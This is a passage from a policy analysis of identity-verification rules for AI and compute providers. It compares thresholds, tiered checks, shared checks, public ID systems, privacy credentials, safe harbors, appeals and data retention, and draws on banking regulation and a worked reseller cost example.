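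Dangerous models can also drop below the threshold as training costs fall. Suppose the price of a calculation halves every two years, and better methods each year halve the number of calculations needed to train a given model. After four years, a training run at the threshold would cost $7 million instead of $28 million, so the rule would cover more ordinary businesses. But a developer could match the original model with a sixteenth of the calculations, for about $440,000, so the rule would miss models as capable as those that prompted it.

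Regulators could instead set the threshold at a share of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. The number of companies above it would then stay small, but older capabilities would gradually fall outside the rule. That is acceptable if defenses have improved in the meantime, and Egan and Heim also thought a society better able to manage AI could raise the threshold. A formula gives companies less to lobby over than a yearly negotiation, but regulators would still need developers to disclose the size of their largest runs.

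A capability threshold applies when a model can do something dangerous, whatever its size. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some small, specialized models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and that their scheme would not catch them. Anthropic and OpenAI apply the same idea to access through their restricted versions. Capability is hard to measure, since someone has to test each model and may miss what a determined user would find. Compute providers can't apply such a threshold because they don't see the model.

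To catch customers who split their orders, Egan and Heim wanted providers to track each customer's total, begin the checks before that total reached the limit, and share information with each other. Antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on what the law allows.

### Lighter checks for low-risk customers

A rule can also require less information from small customers instead of exempting them. Since 2011, Mexican banks have been able to open basic accounts without identification if deposits are capped at a low level, and customers provide more information to get higher limits. An AI company could similarly ask for an email address and a payment card for ordinary use, and for a passport only when a customer wants large volumes or fewer safeguards.

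Until 2025, FATF listed customers whom a bank never meets in person as an example of higher risk. As part of its changes in favor of simplified checks, it now does so only if the bank has not taken suitable precautions. This matters for online services such as AI companies, because nearly all their customers are remote and a law copied from the old standard could have treated all of those customers as higher risk. It is too early to measure how the 2025 changes affect financial exclusion, since countries first have to change their laws and banks have to change their practices.

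The American reform shows that the effect of a risk-based rule depends heavily on its wording. In 2024, FinCEN proposed that a bank's program should take into account "higher risk and lower-risk customers and activities". None of the commenters supported this wording, and they feared that examiners could still punish a bank for moving staff away from low-risk customers. Some also thought the draft would add costs, particularly at smaller institutions, without making the programs work better. FinCEN withdrew the proposal. Under the 2026 version, more attention and resources should go to higher-risk customers "rather than toward lower-risk customers". A tiered rule can still raise a small firm's fixed costs if the firm has to write and defend its own tiers.

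Flexible rules can also lead to more questions for customers. FinCEN's November proposal on company owners would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorization when other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale calls this change politically controversial and warns banks that Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine their reasons for asking. The FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal, and its chairman praised the "greater flexibility" for banks to concentrate on the greatest threats. That flexibility may also give banks another reason to refuse a migrant who owns a shop. A law that lists who qualifies for a light check leaves less room for this than one that lets each provider decide.

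A light check weakens security because it is easy to pass. A criminal with a stolen card can open a basic account, so this option depends on keeping dangerous capabilities and large amounts of compute out of the basic tier.

### Relying on someone else's check

If five companies serve the same customer, four of the five identity checks may add nothing. American rules let a bank rely on another regulated financial institution's identity check if doing so is reasonable and the other institution certifies its program every year under a contract. Supervisors then do not hold the first bank responsible for the other's mistakes. FATF's stricter standards leave final responsibility with the bank that relies on the check. A cautious bank therefore has reason to repeat the check, which removes much of the saving.

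The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal for cloud companies would have let a US company that only resold another provider's service "reference, use, or adopt" that provider's customer identification program by agreement. The reseller would still have been responsible for checking its own customers.

The proposal did not clearly offer this option to foreign resellers, even though they were the most exposed to de-risking. They needed a written program that met the same minimum standards, and their US supplier had to drop them within 30 days if it knew they had not fixed a problem.

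The proposal also let a provider of any size apply for an exemption from identifying customers if it ran a program to detect and stop abuse of its servers. The provider would list warning signs, such as inconsistent identity details or unusual activity, watch for them, and respond by questioning the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. A senior manager or the board would have to approve the program. Before granting an exemption, the Secretary of Commerce would consult the heads of the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

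This might have stopped more attacks than a passport check, because it concerned what customers did with the servers. It would also have spared lawful customers from handing over documents. But a small company could struggle to get five parts of the government to consider its application. The Secretary could also revoke the exemption at any time, which might leave the company needing a complete identification program at short notice. Even exempt providers would still have had to report large AI training runs.

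One factor in the decision was whether the provider had joined a consortium for detecting abuse. The consortium was supposed to give smaller providers tools and expertise, which would have reduced their fixed costs. Large cloud companies would probably have contributed most of the staff and data, and so gained much of the influence over what counted as good practice.

When companies rely on identity checks done by others, they share the mistakes as well as the savings. A genuine customer whom one checker wrongly rejects may lose access everywhere, and a thief who passes once with a stolen document can use the result at every company that accepts it.

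### Public identity systems

A government can make checks cheaper by verifying customers' identities itself. India's Aadhaar system gives each resident a 12-digit number and stores their name, address, date of birth, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. To open an account, a customer gives a bank permission to use the system and confirms their identity with a fingerprint or a code sent to their phone. The government agency sends the bank the customer's details electronically, so nobody has to copy or inspect paper documents.

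Two estimates of the saving differ widely, but both imply that the cost per customer at least halved. The World Bank has reported a fall from about $23 to as little as 15 cents, while International Monetary Fund staff have reported a fall from 12 cents to 6. The estimates probably cover different costs, with the World Bank's $23 including the staff time and paperwork of opening an account.

A cheaper check does little for a small firm if its fixed costs stay the same. For the firm with 5,000 customers in the earlier example, cutting the price of a check from $3 to 15 cents lowers the total cost per customer from $123 to $120.15. If the public system also let the firm run its program for $60,000 a year instead of $600,000, the total would fall to $12.15. Most of the benefit to competition would come from reducing the software, storage and procedures that the firm needs.

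India's Aadhaar system also carries risks. Fingerprint readers sometimes fail for manual workers and old people, whose prints have worn down. A central database gives a great deal of information about the whole population to the government, or to anyone who hacks it. In 2018, India's Supreme Court struck down the provision that let private companies use Aadhaar to verify customers under a contract. Parliament restored a voluntary version for banks and phone companies the following year.

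Because AI companies sell to people in many countries, a developer would also have to connect to dozens of identification systems and keep another method for everyone else. A connection to India's Aadhaar, for example, doesn't help identify a customer in Brazil. Regulators could also take smaller steps, as FinCEN and the bank supervisors did in 2025 when they let banks get a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of from the customer.

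### Proving one fact without giving a name

Many rules depend on only one fact about a customer, such as whether they are an adult or live in a supported country. A digital credential can prove that fact without revealing the rest of the customer's identity.

In one common design, a public agency combines each fact about a person with a random number and converts the pair into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The agency then signs the list of codes. The person's phone stores the facts, the random numbers and the signed list. When she needs to prove that she lives in Canada, her phone sends the AI company only that fact, its random number and the signed list. The company repeats the conversion and checks that the resulting code is on the list. It learns that she lives in Canada, but not her name or birth date.

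A weakness of this approach is that two companies that receive the same signed list can tell they have the same customer. An agency can avoid this by issuing many single-use lists. A more advanced method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the phone show that it holds a valid signature without revealing the signature.

Such credentials would have suited the 2024 cloud proposal, since it exempted Americans and providers needed a way to recognize them. Proof that someone was a "US person" would have been enough. The Bureau asked commenters whether privacy-protecting technology could be used for this, but did not require providers to accept it.

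The technology is further along for age and residence than for professional status. Several US states issue driver's licenses on phones that let holders reveal one fact at a time, and Google began adding zero-knowledge proofs of age to its Wallet app in 2025. EU countries are due to offer their residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. No comparable system exists for proving that someone is a security researcher or works in an accredited laboratory, which the developers need to verify for their restricted programs. OpenAI and Anthropic still refuse digital identity documents.

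Protecting users' privacy may not stop them from leaving. Louisiana's age check for pornography sites did not reveal visitors' names either, but searches for Pornhub still fell sharply. Visitors may have distrusted the system or disliked the extra step.

A developer that discovered a planned attack would also have no name to give the police. It could still ban the attacker if each person's credential produced the same code every time it was used at one company and a different code at every other company. But the attacker could get around the ban by borrowing or buying someone else's credential.

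### Legal protection for providers that follow a procedure

Providers often de-risk because they fear being penalized even if they have been careful. A safe harbor protects a provider that follows a defined procedure, whatever its customer later does.

In the earlier example, a correspondent bank expected to lose $15,000 a year on a respondent once prosecutors became stricter. If isolated mistakes accounted for two-thirds of the chance of a fine, and a safe harbor protected the bank from fines for them, the correspondent would expect to make $5,000 a year and could keep the account.

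FinCEN's 2026 proposal would give banks something close to this. A bank that never sets up an adequate program would get no protection. Once a bank has one, supervisors and FinCEN would take major action only over "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out, not over isolated or technical mistakes. Bank supervisors using FinCEN's authority would have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before a major action and consider its views. In a summary of the proposal, FinCEN says that examiners and auditors should not substitute their "subjective judgment" for a bank's reasonable, risk-based decisions. That would make it easier to prove years later that a check was good enough.

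FinCEN expects the safe harbor to discourage banks from refusing entire categories of customers. It also argues that mass refusals can push people toward services outside the regulated system, where crime is harder to detect. If so, the safe harbor could improve security by keeping more customers where banks can monitor them.

The protection has limits. It would cover banks but not remittance firms, although those firms might gain indirectly if their banks became less cautious. It concerns the Bank Secrecy Act, so it would not have protected a bank from a sanctions case like BNP Paribas's. It also can't make unprofitable customers profitable, and the Treasury's 2023 de-risking strategy found that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. The groups the strategy considered most affected were small and medium-sized remittance and similar firms, nonprofits working in dangerous places,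 and foreign banks that sent few payments.

Nobody can yet measure the effect of the reform because it isn't in force. The comment period ended on June 9. The Federal Reserve published its own proposal in July, after the other bank supervisors published matching ones in April. All of them were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster. K2 Integrity (2026), a consulting firm, says the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final version. That would be December 2027 at the earliest.

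The main danger is that a provider follows the procedure but ignores obvious signs of risk. FinCEN says it does not want "paper programs". If a bank's own testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk and the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk, its program would no longer count as reasonably designed, and the bank could lose the protection.

Critics of the reform gained an argument on December 3. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported that FATF and two other international bodies had found US efforts against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation inadequate. This finding makes any reduction in oversight harder to defend, but it concerns the present system and doesn't show that the reform would make matters worse. FinCEN could reply that banks currently spend too much effort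 on the wrong customers.

An AI rule could use a narrower safe harbor. Under the November chip rule, for example, the Bureau could say that a supplier has done enough to trace a customer's ultimate parent once it has obtained an ownership chart, checked it against company registers and resolved any contradictions. A small data center operator could then serve a Singaporean company with complicated ownership without hiring a lawyer each time. But a Chinese company could also study the list and arrange its ownership to pass the checks.

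The 2024 cloud proposal had a milder protection. If the Bureau inspected a provider's program and found it inadequate, it would tell the provider what was wrong and allow a reasonable time to fix it. Having no program would still have been a violation.

### Reasons, appeals and a right to basic service

A rejected customer who knows the reason can correct a mistake or send a better document. Banks have often given no reason, partly because of the secrecy around suspicious activity reports. In September 2026, FinCEN and the bank supervisors clarified that this secrecy covers the report and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may tell a customer that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud, or ask where some money came from. Under the statement, banks may explain their decisions but don't have to.

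The Treasury's 2023 strategy also favored having banks give nonprofits and remittance firms longer notice, where possible, before closing their accounts. Longer notice gives a charity time to find another bank before it misses a payroll, though it still loses the account.

The European Union goes further. A 2014 directive gives anyone legally resident in the EU, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address, the right to a basic payment account. The bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must normally give the specific reason in writing, free of charge, and explain how to complain. It must also give two months' notice before closing an account, except in cases such as deliberate use for crime.

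Despite this right, a bank must refuse to open an account if doing so would break the rules against money laundering. A cautious bank can interpret that exception broadly, which may help explain why the European Banking Authority still found banks shutting out asylum seekers in 2022. A right to an account works better if supervisors also state which documents are enough for someone without a passport.

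The AI equivalent of a right to a bank account would be a right to use a basic model, with its safeguards on, without showing an identity document. ChatGPT already does something similar by giving its teen version to adults who decline an age check. The right would add little security risk if the basic model could not do much harm. It would be harder to justify on grounds of need than a right to a bank account, and companies would object to serving people who pay nothing. The right would matter more if a law required every provider to check identities.

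Appeals are expensive at scale, as in the earlier example of a chatbot with 100 million lawful users. A small company would have far fewer appeals but might have nobody trained to handle them. Giving reasons for a rejection also helps dishonest applicants. A forger who is told which security feature a passport lacked will probably include it on the next attempt, so a company may have to give less detail when it suspects fraud.

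The 2024 cloud proposal would have required each provider to plan for honest customers who failed verification. The provider's program would have had to describe how it would verify someone without the usual documents, whether that person could use a restricted account in the meantime, and what redress they would have. The provider would also have had to report to the Bureau each year how often it couldn't verify a customer. No AI company publishes such a figure today, so outsiders can't tell how common false rejections are.

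### Keeping less data

A breach can't expose a passport scan that the company has already deleted. Rules on how long companies keep ID data therefore affect how much damage a breach does, and perhaps how many people are willing to verify their identity.

Imagine a company that verifies 1 million new customers a year, each of whom stays for three years. How many people's documents it holds at any time depends on when it deletes them:

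| When the company deletes the document | People's documents held at one time |
|---|---|
| Five years after the account closes, as at US banks | 8 million |
| Two years after the account closes, the minimum in the 2024 cloud proposal | 5 million |
| Seven days after the check, as for ChatGPT's age checks | About 19,000 |

A breach under the seven-day policy would expose less than 1% as many people's images as one under either of the longer ones.

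The Bureau chose a two-year retention period so that the police could still get records if they later suspected an account of hosting an attack. But the police may not need scans of identity documents. The proposal let a provider keep either a copy of a document or a description of it, along with the customer's details and the result of the check. A provider could therefore have deleted the scan and kept the name, the type of document and the date, but it could not have re-examined the scan if someone later discovered that the document was forged.

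The proposal also required providers to protect the records, for example with encryption, and to limit access to employees who needed it. The Bureau asked whether it should require providers to securely delete data from customers who turned out to be American.

### A small reseller under two rules

An example with invented figures shows the effect of combining these options. A 20-person firm in Denver resells compute and model access to 3,000 customers in the US, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Vietnam and Kenya. It has 2,600 small customers that pay $1,000 a year on average, 380 medium ones that pay $20,000, and 20 large ones that pay $240,000. The firm keeps 20% of its $15 million revenue after paying its suppliers, and its profit after salaries and other costs is $300,000.

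Under a flat rule, every customer gets the same full check each year, which takes an hour of staff time and costs $120. The firm runs its own program for $150,000 a year and spends $10,000 on each foreign country to keep up with its laws, documents and company registers. It has only 40 customers in Kenya, all small. They bring in $8,000 after the suppliers' share, which does not cover the cost of serving the country, so the firm stops serving Kenya. Elsewhere, one in ten small customers leaves rather than go through the check.

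Under a tiered rule, the firm screens small customers automatically for $2 each. It pays a verification company $40 to check each medium customer and spends $1,000 on full due diligence for each large one. The large customers are in the US, Germany and Singapore, so it needs detailed knowledge of only two foreign countries. It also adopts its supplier's program, which reduces the cost of running a program to $40,000.

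| Yearly cost to the reseller | Flat rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | $150,000 | $40,000 |
| Keeping up with foreign countries | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Checking customers | $324,480 | $40,400 |
| Income lost with departing customers | $59,200 | $0 |
| Total | $573,680 | $100,400 |
| Profit or loss afterward | $273,680 loss | $199,600 profit |

The tiers save the firm more than the shared program does. The firm would still make $89,600 with tiers and its own program, but it would lose $163,680 with a flat rule and the supplier's program. Even the flat rule wouldn't necessarily close the firm, because raising prices by just under 2% would cover the loss. Whether it could raise them depends on its competitors, and a large cloud company with cheaper checks might not have to raise its prices.

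The Kenyan customers keep their service under the tiered rule without having to prove anything more about themselves, because the firm no longer has to study Kenyan documents to sell someone $1,000 of compute.

How much security the tiers give up depends on the threat. If the lowest tier ends at $5,000 a year, a customer that wanted to rent 760 H100s for a year would need more than 2,600 small accounts, and the firm would almost certainly notice. Hackers who need one cheap server would easily pass the automatic screening. The flat rule would at least force them to use a stolen or borrowed identity, and some would give up or make a mistake.

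### The options compared

None of the eight options does much to prevent regulatory capture. Several give large firms something new to influence, such as the level of a threshold, the terms of a shared program or the steps that qualify a firm for legal protection. Publishing drafts and meeting records would do more to prevent capture.

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence and examples above. "Mixed" means an option helps some companies or users and harms others.

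| Option | Entrenchment | De-risking | Exclusion | Displacement | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Large reduction | Large reduction below the threshold | Large reduction | Large reduction | May worsen it |
| Lighter checks | Some reduction | Some reduction | Large reduction | Large reduction | Little effect |
| Relying on another's check | Mixed | Some reduction | Mixed | Some reduction | May worsen it |
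| Public identity systems | Some reduction | Some reduction | Mixed | Mixed | Little effect |
| Single-fact credentials | Little effect | Little effect | Mixed | Uncertain | Little effect |
| Safe harbors | Some reduction | Large reduction where fines are the cause | Some reduction | Little effect | May worsen it |
| Reasons, appeals and basic service | May worsen it slightly | Some reduction | Large reduction | Some reduction | Little effect |
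| Shorter data retention | Little effect | Little effect | Some reduction | Some reduction | Little effect |
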